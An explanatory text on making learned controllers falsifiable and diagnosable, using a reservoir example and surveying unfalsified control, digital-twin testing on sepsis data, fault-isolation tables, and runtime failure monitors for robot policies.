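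A learned policy could, for example, control a reservoir better than a fixed rule. Suppose the reservoir has 20 units of empty space, its gate can release 10 units a day, and a storm brings in 16 units a day. A fixed rule that opens the gate only when the reservoir is full prevents overflow if the storm lasts one day. If the storm lasts four days, the reservoir fills after a day and a quarter, and 16.5 units overflow during the rest of the storm. A policy that opened the gate when the storm began would let only 4 units overflow, and one that opened it a day earlier would prevent the overflow.

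A learned policy could learn this if its designers trained it on simulated four-day storms and gave it a forecast. Outside its training conditions, the policy is harder to predict than the fixed rule, whose overflow anyone can calculate in advance. The designers can use both, letting the learned policy open the gate early and keeping the fixed rule to open it when the reservoir is full. The overflow in this storm would then be at most 16.5 units, even if the learned policy never opened the gate. The fixed rule would not stop the learned policy from opening the gate for storms that never arrive, so the owner would still need to limit how much water the policy may waste.

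## Making a learned controller falsifiable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it. For example, the designers can say that the fixed rule will let at most 16.5 units overflow in the four-day storm, and one such storm could prove them wrong. Designers can also make falsifiable claims about a learned controller, even if nobody can explain how it chooses its actions.

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability a requirement for scientific hypotheses in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1935. He argued that observations can disprove a general claim but cannot prove it. Suppose the claim is that a controller never lets the reservoir overflow in storms of a certain kind. A single overflow in such a storm disproves the claim, but a hundred such storms without an overflow do not prove it, because the next storm could be different.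 Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, read Popper's work as a proposed solution to Hume's problem of induction. On this view, a hypothesis that has passed every test so far is only unfalsified, not validated.

This solves part of the problem, because an overflow refutes the claim by deduction, without Hume's uniformity principle. But the designers also have to choose a controller for future use, and relying on one because it has passed its tests so far is still induction. For example, the log with $u=-0.7x$ left two plants unfalsified, and a controller that worked well on one was unstable on the other.

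### Claims that an observation could refute

A vague claim about the reservoir might be that the learned policy handles storms safely. If the dam overflowed, its designers could still reply that the storm was exceptional or the damage small. A testable claim states four things in advance, here for a policy that opens the gate a day before a storm:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 20 units of empty space and no inflow on the day before the storm, then at most 16 units a day for at most four days |
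| Predicted behaviour | At least 6 units of space stay empty |
| Tolerance | 1 unit, for errors in measuring the level |
| Refuting observation | Under these conditions, a measured space of less than 5 units |

The prediction follows from the fact that the gate releases 10 units a day. Opening it a day early increases the empty space from 20 units to 30, and each day of the storm then fills 6 of those units.

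The same reasoning predicts that 18 units will remain after two days of such a storm. If the designers measure only 12, they learn without an overflow that something in their reasoning is wrong. A claim that covers only the worst storm may go untested for decades, so it helps to use the same assumptions to make predictions about ordinary storms as well.

A claim about a probability needs a rule for how much contrary evidence refutes it. Suppose the designers claim that the yearly risk of an overflow is at most 1 in 200. One overflow in thirty years is weak evidence against the claim, because at a risk of exactly 1 in 200 there would be at least one overflow 14% of the time. There would be two or more only 1% of the time. The designers could therefore announce beforehand that two or more overflows in thirty years will count as a refutation, and accept at most a 1% chance of rejecting a true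 claim.

### Testing a controller that never ran

Engineers can sometimes use an old log to refute a claim about a controller that has never operated the plant. Safonov and Tsao (1995), in *The unfalsified control concept*, presented a method that needs neither a model of the plant nor a trial run. It applies to controllers that follow a reference $r$, which is the value somebody wants the output to have, such as a target water level. The method has five steps:

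1. Choose a set of candidate controllers, and a specification that the closed loop should meet for every reference.
2. For each candidate, calculate the reference that would have made it choose exactly the recorded actions, given the recorded observations. Engineers call this the fictitious reference.
3. Check whether the recorded actions and observations meet the specification for that reference.
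4. Discard the candidates that fail.
5. Use one of the remaining candidates, and repeat the test as new data arrive.

Suppose that the log contains one sample, with action $u=2$ and output $y=1$, and that each candidate follows the law $u=K(r-y)$. Solving for the reference gives

$$r = y + \frac{u}{K}.$$

For $K=1$ the reference is 3, and for $K=4$ it is 1.5. If the controller with $K=4$ had been running with a reference of 1.5, it would have calculated $4\times(1.5-1)=2$, the action in the log. The plant would have received the same input and responded the same way. The sample therefore counts as a trial of this controller, although a different one was running when it was recorded.

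A common specification limits the squared error and squared action, added up over the record, to a multiple $\gamma$ of the squared reference:

$$\sum\big[(r-y)^2+u^2\big]\le\gamma\sum r^2$$

For $K=1$, the left side is $4+4=8$ and the squared reference is 9, a ratio of 0.89. For $K=4$, the left side is 4.25 and the squared reference is 2.25, a ratio of 1.89. If $\gamma=1.5$, the sample falsifies $K=4$ but not $K=1$.

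Hidden reasons for the recorded actions don't invalidate this test, because it uses only what the plant received and how it responded. This is a great advantage for a log like the reservoir's. But the second step, finding the reference, can be difficult for a learned controller. Markovsky notes in *Unfalsified control of linear time-invariant systems* that it is a hard problem for nonlinear controllers in general. Sometimes no reference would reproduce the record, and then the log does not test the controller.

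### When a destabilising controller passes

Markovsky shows that the test can fail to falsify a controller that makes the plant unstable. In his example, the output changes at a rate equal to the action, $\dot y=u$. Under the law $u=K(r-y)$, the output moves towards the reference $r$ if $K$ is positive and away from it if $K$ is negative.

Suppose engineers recorded the plant for ten seconds under a good controller, $K=1$, with a constant reference of 1. The output rose as $1-e^{-t}$ and the action faded as $e^{-t}$. They now test the bad candidate $K=-0.5$:

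1. Its fictitious reference is $y+u/K = 1-3e^{-t}$.
2. The squared error and squared action add up to 2.5 over the ten seconds, and the squared reference adds up to 8.5. The ratio is 0.29.
3. If the limit is $\gamma=3$, the candidate passes easily. It would also pass if the engineers checked the ratio at every moment, because it never exceeds about 2.1.

Yet with the plain reference of 1, this candidate would have driven the output to about −147 within ten seconds. The log corresponds to a single reference, for which the unstable loop happens not to diverge. A longer recording would only lower the ratio.

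Markovsky uses Willems' fundamental lemma to remedy this when the plant is linear and controllable. The lemma lets engineers use a sufficiently varied log, instead of a model, to calculate how a candidate controller would respond to any reference. In a simulated example, 50 samples recorded under one controller were enough to reproduce the ten-step responses of another.

The remedy requires assumptions about the plant, which the method otherwise avoids. It also needs data with more variation than normal operation may provide, and the log with the constant reference would not vary enough. Engineers can add random variations to the actions, but Markovsky points out that this makes the running controller perform worse.

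Another remedy is to keep testing the chosen controller while it runs, since an unstable loop soon produces data that count against it. Wang and Safonov, in *Stability of Unfalsified Adaptive Control Using Multiple Controllers*, score every candidate continually and switch to the best one when the active controller scores worse by more than a small margin. The score must be cost-detectable, which roughly means that it grows without limit if the data contradict the stability of the controller in use. They proved that the switching then stops after finitely many changes and that the loop is stable, assuming nothing about the plant except that at least one candidate can stabilise it. They also describe a score that is not cost-detectable, based on how well several plant models predict the output. With that score, an algorithm can reject a good controller and settle permanently on a destabilising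 one.

The theorem does not limit what happens before the switching stops. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, simulated a plant that is unstable without control, using two candidate controllers, of which the one with a gain of 2 stabilises the plant and the one with a gain of 0.5 does not. The algorithm started with the stabilising controller and could switch every five seconds. After five seconds it switched to the other, which had scored better on the data so far, and five seconds later it switched back.

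When the plant started further from rest, the bad controller stayed in the loop for 20 seconds. The control signal passed 7,400, although the reference only varied between −1 and 1. More frequent switching did not reliably help. With switches allowed every second, the bad controller was in the loop twice, for seven seconds in total. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that there is no general limit on how long a destabilising controller can remain in the loop.

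Jin, Chang and Safonov later proposed a score that gives older data less weight. It detects instability sooner if the plant changes slowly or infrequently, and reduces the problem that Dehghani and colleagues found. Even a brief period under a destabilising controller could be too long for a dam, so the owner would still need a fallback that does not depend on the scores.

### How large a disturbance the data require

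Robust controllers rely on a different kind of claim, that disturbances stay within a set $\mathcal W$. Hühnerbein and colleagues object to engineers who choose this set too cautiously, which reduces performance, or who assume Gaussian noise without justification. They calculate two sizes for the set from recorded actions and measurements. Both calculations require that the model, with the right disturbances added, reproduce the record exactly.

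Suppose the reservoir's level gauge is exact but its inflow meter may be wrong by up to 1 unit a day. The designers compare the change in storage with the measured inflow and release. On three days, the unexplained differences are +4, 0 and −5 units. Allowing for the meter's error, the true disturbance was between 3 and 5 on the first day, between −1 and 1 on the second, and between −6 and −4 on the third.

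The optimistic method looks for the smallest set that contains at least one possible explanation of the record. Here that set is all disturbances of up to 4 units in either direction, because the third day's disturbance must have been at least that large. The pessimistic method looks for the smallest set that contains every possible explanation. This set goes up to 6 units, because the third day's disturbance may have been that large.

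The data therefore falsify any limit below 4. A limit of 4 or more is consistent with the data, but it must be at least 6 to cover everything that may have happened on those three days. The disturbance on the fourth day could still exceed both numbers.

Hühnerbein and colleagues proved that the optimistic size never falls as data accumulate, because any set that explains the whole record also explains each part of it. The pessimistic size can rise or fall, since a later measurement may rule out an earlier explanation. It may also be infinite if the instruments don't measure part of the plant, because enormous disturbances could have cancelled out there without affecting any measurement. The designers then need a further assumption to obtain a finite size.

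They tried both methods on a simulated pendulum on a moving cart. They used a linear model of the nonlinear pendulum, so the "disturbance" was the model's error. The pessimistic size was always at least as large as the optimistic one, as their theory predicts.

The example also shows why a new controller can invalidate either size. For small swings, the error from treating gravity's torque on a pendulum as linear in the angle grows roughly with the cube of the angle. If a new controller let the pendulum swing twice as far, the error would be about eight times as large, and the old record would not contain an error of that size.

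### Testing a digital twin

A digital twin simulates how a real system would respond to different actions. Cornish and colleagues call a twin correct if its outcomes have the same distribution as the real system's for every starting condition and every sequence of actions. Designers could safely plan with a correct twin, so they would like to use their data to certify that a twin is correct.

Certifying the twin would require a hypothesis that guarantees its correctness and data that prove the hypothesis. No log can provide that proof without an added assumption, such as the absence of unmeasured confounders, because a log alone does not determine what would have happened under other actions.

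Cornish and colleagues reverse the logic. They look for a statement that must be true if the twin is correct, and then for data that contradict it. Worst-case causal bounds provide such statements. In the two-entry reservoir log, the probability of danger under $do(\text{open})$ lies between 5.48% and 79.48%, however strong the confounding. A correct twin must predict a value in that range. Four possible twins show how this differs from comparing predictions with the 21.1% in the log:

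| Twin's prediction for an open gate | Comparison with the log | Test against the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Fails | Fails |
| 6.8% (the true value) | Fails | Passes |
| 21.1% | Passes | Passes |
| 50% | Fails | Passes |

The direct comparison rejects the only correct twin and accepts a wrong one. The bounds never exclude a correct twin, but here they are wide enough that two wrong ones also pass. If the designers also assume that opening the gate never causes danger, the upper limit falls to 8.12% and both wrong twins fail, but a twin might then fail because the assumption is false.

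With finite data, the bounds and the twin's average are both estimates. The test allows a margin of error for each and rejects the twin only if its average is still outside the bounds. The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, so the limit on the test's error rate holds at any sample size.

The method can also test predictions for patients whose condition develops in a particular way during treatment. The log doesn't contain how a patient's condition would have developed under treatments they did not receive. Cornish and colleagues therefore follow each record only while its treatments match the sequence being tested, and assume the worst case after that.

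They applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. The data came from 11,677 sepsis patients in intensive care at a Boston hospital, with hourly records for their first four hours. Each action was one of 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They used data from 583 patients to choose which predictions to test and data from the other 11,094 to test them, so that no prediction was tested on the data that had suggested it.

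This produced 1,442 hypotheses, half of them that a prediction was not too low and half that it was not too high. The data rejected 85, or 5.9%, across nine physiological quantities. Chloride accounted for 24 rejections, sodium for 21, potassium for 13 and skin temperature for 10. The rejections also showed that Pulse tended to underestimate chloride and skin temperature and overestimate sodium and glucose. A developer can use this to find the faulty part of the simulator, and a doctor can give those outputs less weight.

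Manski's original bounds, which can't account for how a patient develops during treatment, led to the rejection of 22 of 690 hypotheses (3.2%). Margins based on resampling the data instead of Hoeffding's inequality raised the main count of rejections from 85 to 281, but their error rate is only approximately correct.

The test assumes that the records are independent and come from one distribution, and that this distribution will still apply when people use the twin. The first assumption is more plausible for thousands of patients than for successive days of one reservoir. The second would fail if the hospital began to admit a different kind of patient.

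### False alarms

Running many tests makes it likely that some will reject a true hypothesis. If all 1,442 hypotheses had been true and each test had a 5% error rate, about 72 rejections could have occurred by chance. Without a correction, 85 rejections would have been weak evidence against Pulse.

Cornish and colleagues used Holm's method, which compares each test's p-value, the smallest error rate at which the test would still reject, with a threshold. It starts with the smallest p-value and rejects if that is at most $0.05/1442$, or about 0.000035. The threshold for the next is $0.05/1441$, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The probability of even one false rejection among all the tests is then at most 5%, so the 85 rejections are strong evidence that the twin is wrong somewhere.

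This also makes real errors harder to detect. At the strictest level, the Hoeffding margins are about 70% wider than for a single test at 5%. Designers can limit this effect by testing only the predictions that matter most for the controller's decisions.

Monitoring a running controller raises the same problem. A daily check with a 1% error rate will produce three or four false alarms a year on average, and operators who get used to them may ignore a real alarm.

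### What follows from a passed or failed test

Pulse's heart rate passed all 162 of its tests. It may have passed because it is accurate, because the bounds were wide, or because few patients matched the conditions. Passing a test is stronger evidence for a claim when the test would have been more likely to fail if the claim were false. Before running a test, designers can therefore ask how large an error in the controller or twin would have to be for the test to detect it.

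The same applies to a controller's record in operation. Thirty years of ordinary weather do not test the claim about the four-day storm, because the conditions it describes never arose. Engineers can search a simulator for storms in which the claim fails, but the result applies to the real dam only if the simulator is accurate in those storms.

A failed test is also ambiguous, because a prediction normally follows from several assumptions together. Suppose the designers measure 12 units of space after the two-day storm instead of the predicted 18. The prediction assumed that the policy opened the gate a day early, that the gate released 10 units a day, that the level gauge and the inflow meter were accurate, and that no other water entered. In symbols, if $C$ is the claim about the policy and $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the other assumptions, the measurement shows only that

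$$\text{not}\,(C \text{ and } A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n).$$

At least one of them is false, but the measurement does not show which. Shahin and colleagues' comparison of hospitals had the same limitation, since a difference in outcomes could refute any of three conditions.

Designers can use this to protect a favourite controller from every refutation. If they blame the gauge each time a prediction fails, their claim is no longer falsifiable in practice, however precisely they wrote it down. They can guard against this by listing the other assumptions beforehand and testing them separately, for example with a second level gauge.

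## Making a learned controller diagnosable

When designers measure 12 units of empty space instead of the predicted 18, they must find out which assumption is false before they can repair the system. Engineers divide this work into detection (noticing that something is wrong) and isolation (working out which fault is responsible). A system is diagnosable if the available signals can distinguish each possible fault from the others.

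Isolation matters because different faults need different responses. Engineers can recalibrate a drifting gauge and free a stuck gate, but a leak through the dam may force them to lower the reservoir and warn the town.

A claim about a controller can be falsifiable even if the system is not diagnosable. An overflow refutes the claim that the dam never overflows, but does not show whether the policy, the gate or a gauge was at fault. Interpretability, the extent to which a person can understand how a controller computes its actions, differs from both. A rule that opens the gate when the reservoir is full is easy to understand, but understanding it does not help to tell a drifting gauge from a leak.

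### A fault table for the reservoir

A residual signal is the difference between a measurement and what a model predicted. Suppose that the reservoir has two level gauges, a meter on the inflow and a meter on the release. Each day, a program calculates three residuals:

1. Mass balance: the change in storage according to the first gauge, minus the metered inflow, plus the metered release.
2. Gate: the metered release minus the release that the commanded opening should produce.
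3. Gauges: the first level reading minus the second.

All three stay near zero while everything works. In the table, 1 means that a fault moves the residual away from zero:

| Fault | Mass balance | Gate | Gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gauge drifts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate sticks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unmetered leak | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A drifting gauge shows a change in storage that never happened, so its readings conflict with those of the meters and the second gauge. A small drift hardly changes the release expected from the gate. A stuck gate releases the wrong amount of water, but the meter records that amount, so the mass balance still holds. A leak lowers the level without passing through the meter, and both gauges show the fall.

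Without the second gauge, the last column disappears, and drift and leak both give (1, 0). Engineers would still detect a fault, but no amount of data from the same instruments would show whether it was drift or a leak.

Because measurements are noisy, each residual also needs a threshold. If the daily error in the mass balance has a standard deviation of 0.5 units, a threshold of 1.29 units gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy days. A leak of 1 unit a day would exceed that threshold on only 28% of days. If the errors are independent, averaging over ten days lowers the threshold to 0.41 units and catches the leak almost every time, but the alarm may take ten days.

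### Measuring the separation between faults

A fault table shows whether two faults differ, but not whether the difference is large enough to see through the noise. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, define diagnosability as a number. Engineers write a model for each fault on a list, and each model predicts the next measurement. With a single measurement, the definition is

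$$\lambda = \min_{m}\ \text{average of}\ \ \mathbb E\left[\frac{(\hat y_{\text{true}}-\hat y_m)^2}{S_m}\right].$$

Here $\hat y_{\text{true}}$ is the prediction under the true fault, $\hat y_m$ is the prediction under a wrong fault $m$, and $S_m$ is the predicted variance of model $m$'s errors. The average is over a window of recent time steps, and the minimum corresponds to the wrong fault that is hardest to rule out. If $\lambda$ is zero, the predicted measurements under at least one wrong fault are the same as those under the true fault.

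The controller's actions affect the separation. Suppose the gate is stuck shut. When the controller orders no release, a healthy gate and a stuck one both release nothing, so the separation is zero. If the controller orders a release of 1 unit and the variance is 0.25, the separation is $1/0.25=4$. An order for 2 units raises it to 16.

Active fault identification means choosing actions that reveal faults, as when a driver taps the brakes to check them. With several possible faults, an action may separate one pair well and another pair not at all, so Kong and colleagues choose the action with the highest geometric mean of the separations. An action that separates three pairs by 30, 6 and 0 has an ordinary average of 12 but a geometric mean of 0, so their method would prefer an action that separates every pair by 4.

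After each measurement, their program does the following:

1. It rejects any fault model whose recent errors are too large or too small for the variance it expects.
2. It updates the probabilities of the remaining faults by Bayes' rule. If it has rejected every model, it makes all the listed faults equally probable again.
3. It names a fault once that fault's probability exceeds 95%. If none does by the end of the run, it reports that the fault is not on the list.

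Kong and colleagues tested this on two simulated water tanks with three possible leaks, running 500 simulations for each setting. In 20% of runs, the true fault was missing from the list. The error rate fell to nearly zero as the window grew with chosen actions, and fell more slowly with ordinary actions. When they removed the rejection and resetting steps, the error rate settled at 20%, because the program selected a listed fault whenever the true one was missing.

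In one simulation, a satellite orbiting Mars had lost some of its turning force about one of three axes. Under ordinary control, the diagnostic error rate stayed above 45% even with long observation windows, but actions chosen to test for the fault reduced it quickly. Halving the force available for the test made the diagnosis less reliable.

Such tests have to be safe under every fault on the list. Safe tests of the heating device described earlier could yield only 1 nat of evidence about its wear, and active identification cannot overcome such a limit.

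### Residuals from neural networks

The reservoir's mass balance comes from physics, but an accurate physical model of a truck's exhaust system may cost too much to build. In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025) train neural networks to make the predictions instead. They use the system's equations to divide it into small parts, each of which only certain faults can affect. They train the networks only on recordings of normal operation, because recordings of faults are scarce.

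For each part, several networks predict a measurement and the variance of their own errors. If their predictions differ widely, the program treats the conditions as unfamiliar and ignores the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted values. Otherwise it raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 2.58 predicted standard deviations, so the threshold rises when the system is naturally erratic.

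In this scheme, a residual below its threshold does not count as evidence. At the reservoir, an alarm from the mass balance alone could mean either a leak or a drifting gauge, since a small drift might not yet have triggered the comparison of gauges. An alarm from the gauge comparison would point to drift and rule out a leak as the only fault. If that alarm were false, engineers would discard the true explanation, which is why Mohammadi and colleagues prioritize avoiding false alarms.

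They compared their method with fixed thresholds that ignored the networks' uncertainty:

| System | False alarms: fixed threshold | False alarms: new method | Missed faults: fixed threshold | Missed faults: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two water tanks (simulated) | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust treatment | 15.0% | 3.7% | 36.5% | 50.9% |
| Petrol engine air supply | 2.5% | 0.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

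False alarms fell by more than two thirds in every system, but missed faults increased. The percentages refer to individual moments, so a method that misses a fault at half of those moments may still report it soon after it begins.

One network in the tank experiment kept raising false alarms because it had learned a correlation between signals instead of how the water flowed. Dividing the system into parts helps because a recording of a blocked pipe shows normal behaviour in every part that the blockage cannot affect, so engineers can use it as extra training data for those parts. Agreement between the networks is a weaker safeguard because, as Mohammadi and colleagues warn, networks may agree about an unusual input if that input had little influence during training.

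### Finding the fault inside a learned policy

The reservoir's three residuals would not reveal a bad decision. If the learned policy keeps the gate shut through a storm, all three stay at zero because the gate follows its command, the gauge readings agree and the water balance holds.

A single network that turns forecasts and levels directly into gate positions gives engineers little to compare with measurements. They can see that it opened the gate too late, but not whether it underestimated the storm or was wrong about how fast the gate empties the reservoir. A modular design might have one component that predicts the inflow, another that predicts the level for a given inflow and gate position, and a third that chooses the gate position. Once the real values are known, engineers can calculate the residual for each prediction. If the first component predicted an inflow of 6 units and 16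 arrived, the forecast was wrong. If the forecast was right but the level rose faster than predicted, the engineers should check the second component. If both predictions were right, the fault is probably in the third.

The same separation would help explain why the driverless cars entered closed freeway lanes. A log of what the software recognised would show whether it had missed the construction zone or prioritised another hazard.

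Designers can also attach a prediction to an existing network. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Before the robot carries out a proposed movement, a second network predicts a compressed description of what the camera will see afterwards and scores how closely this description resembles past failures. A separate score covers the current image, and either score can raise an alarm.

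On one set of simulated tasks, the method of Liu and colleagues raised its first alarm in failed runs 33% of the way through on average, counting a missed failure as 100%. The most accurate competing monitor averaged 81%, but its balanced accuracy was higher, at 0.81 against 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a monitor detects and the share of successful runs it does not flag. Engineers could later compare the predicted description with the real one to get a residual for the movement's effect. But the description is a list of unlabeled numbers, so they could not tell from a large residual alone what had gone wrong.

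### Causal repair

When a controller has already failed, engineers can ask which of its decisions they would have had to change. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, answer this without looking inside the network:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells and the outputs into intervals. The controller then becomes a table with one action per cell.
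2. Fill in the table at random and run it in a simulator, repeating this until a table meets the goal.
3. Move the successful table back towards the original in small steps, and undo any step that makes the failure return.

The cells that still differ are the diagnosis. Had the controller acted differently in those cells, it would have succeeded.

The test case was a car too weak to drive straight up the hill out of a valley, so it must first roll back up the opposite slope. The original controller missed the deadline of 110 time steps, and the repaired controller reached the top in time. The inputs, position and speed, were divided into 252 cells, and the two controllers differed in 153 of them. This localises the fault poorly. A run of 110 steps can pass through at most 110 cells, so at least 43 of the changes cannot have affected the result, even though the method is supposed to return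 a minimal set.

If the search fails, the controller may still be at fault. Lu and colleagues tried 3,838 tables without success, so they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one table in 1,000 would succeed. But each table has 252 cells with 20 possible actions in each, so even a tiny share of all possible tables is an enormous number.

The method requires an exact simulator without randomness, and it repairs the controller for one starting state. From a different starting state, the repaired controller might fail where the original would have succeeded.

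### Detecting failures while a robot works

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the usual way to score monitors that raise alarms while a learned robot policy is running. An alarm at any point in a run counts as a detection if the run fails and as a false alarm if it succeeds. The detection time is the moment of the first alarm in a failed run.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a monitor called FIPER that needs no examples of failure. It measures how unfamiliar the camera images are, and how widely the policy's proposed movements scatter when it generates several for the same situation. They set the thresholds from 10 to 50 successful runs per task. The averages over three simulated and two real tasks depend heavily on the rule for raising an alarm:

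| Alarm rule | Failures caught | False alarms | First alarm, as share of time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, strict threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The strict threshold has a guaranteed limit on false alarms in familiar conditions, which Römer and colleagues set at between 1% and 10%. The measured rate, 16%, was higher, probably because many test runs used altered objects or positions. The guarantee does not cover the sensitive threshold. It also does not limit missed failures, because proving such a limit would require examples of failure.

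In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) train a second network to represent the activity of one layer of the policy as a small number of active features. They name a feature only if it reliably accompanies a recorded fact, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". If a robot closes its gripper short of a bowl while the closing feature is active and the nearness feature is not, their monitor reports that the policy decided to close too early.

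In simulation with one widely used policy, the monitor detected 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. Its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. A monitor of the layer's entire activity detected 95% of failures, with false alarms in 6% of successful runs and a median alarm 25 steps after the failure began.

On a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best variant of the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Operators usually reacted about two seconds after the trouble began, so the alarm came roughly when the failure did. The sample is small, and the main version of the monitor did not clearly do better than chance on this robot.

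The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. The monitor's written note gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases with another policy in simulation, and in 3 of the 8 cases that the experimenters could score on the stove task. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to named features that cover too few stages of a task. Readable signals make a policy more interpretable, but it becomes diagnosable only if those signals differ between types of failure.

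### Early warning or elapsed time

Robots in these tests usually stop when they succeed, while failing runs continue until the time limit. A timer that raises an alarm after a fixed period can therefore score well without using any sensor. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a timer with FIPER on the same five tasks, and the timer matched or beat FIPER on four of them. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the timer had a balanced accuracy of 0.97 and FIPER 0.71.

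They ran a single policy on 816 new attempts to confirm the reason. The clock scored 0.50, the same as guessing, when every attempt lasted equally long, and 0.97 when attempts ended at success.

However, a clock raises its alarm late, and it never significantly outperformed FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms. Ahmed and colleagues also compared their monitor with a time rule. The time rule raised its alarm 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for the named features. These monitors therefore detect more than elapsed time, but accuracy over whole runs is a poor measure of how much more. In a separate test with 1,248 attempts of equal length, Li and colleagues found that camera images added very little to what a monitor could already predict from the robot's position and movements.

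### When an alarm is too late to help

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured whether anyone could have acted on an alarm. They saved a simulated robot's complete state at regular intervals, then restarted from these checkpoints and tried different responses, running 128,340 continuations in total.

One policy failed in 66 attempts. In 14 of them, it had an estimated chance of success of at least 50% from at least one checkpoint if it carried on. Adding a scripted recovery as an option, in which the arm pauses, releases the object and backs away before trying again, raised this number to 34. In the other 32, neither response had an estimated chance of 50% at any checkpoint, however early the alarm.

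Stopping the robot and starting again is always possible, but every false alarm wastes an attempt that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that even a detector that recognised every failure at the very start could raise false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs before the resets lost more time than they saved. Every failure in their tests was a timeout, so stopping early saved only time. FIPER's false-alarm rate of 35% would be far too high under those conditions. But many more false alarms would be acceptable if a failure could injure somebody or flood a town.

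### Faults that are not on the list

The reservoir's table lists three faults, but the real cause may be one it doesn't list. A faulty release meter would give (1, 1, 0), which matches no row, so engineers would at least learn that the table was incomplete. A leak combined with a stuck gate gives the same pattern. An inflow meter that reads too high is more misleading. It gives (1, 0, 0), the same pattern as a leak, so engineers might spend weeks looking for a leak that doesn't exist. Kong and colleagues' guarantee for unlisted faults assumes that the fault can be distinguished from every listed one, which is untrue of this inflow meter fault.

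Every fault table also depends on a causal model of which faults affect which signals. A residual based on the sugar mill's old theory, that closing the flap reduced the torque, would have indicated a broken flap whenever a working one closed. Causal repair has the same weakness, because it can only attribute a failure to decisions that matter in its simulator. Engineers can test such a model by deliberately causing each fault, as they did for the truck by fitting partly blocked components. At a dam, they can hold the gate still for an hour or offset a gauge, but they cannot create a leak.

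### What modularity may cost

Modular designs can perform worse than a single network, because each component passes on only what its designers thought the next one would need. Suppose the weather forecast gives a 25% chance of a storm bringing 16 units of water a day, and otherwise no inflow. If one component passes on only the average, 4 units a day, the component that sets the gate position receives the same input as it would for a steady inflow of 4 units. A single network with access to the whole forecast could learn to open the gate early.

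The designers can reduce this loss by passing on the probabilities instead of the average, though they may not foresee every detail that matters. The size of the loss in a real plant would have to be measured. The experiments of Mohammadi and colleagues and of Ahmed and colleagues do not measure it, because they test diagnosis and not control.

But a controller can sometimes be diagnosed without being modular. Ahmed and colleagues left the policy unchanged and only read its internal activity. At the reservoir, a single network could choose the gate position while separate models predicted the inflow and the water level. The models' residuals would show whether the weather and the reservoir had behaved as expected. If both had, the engineers would have good reason to examine the network's decision.
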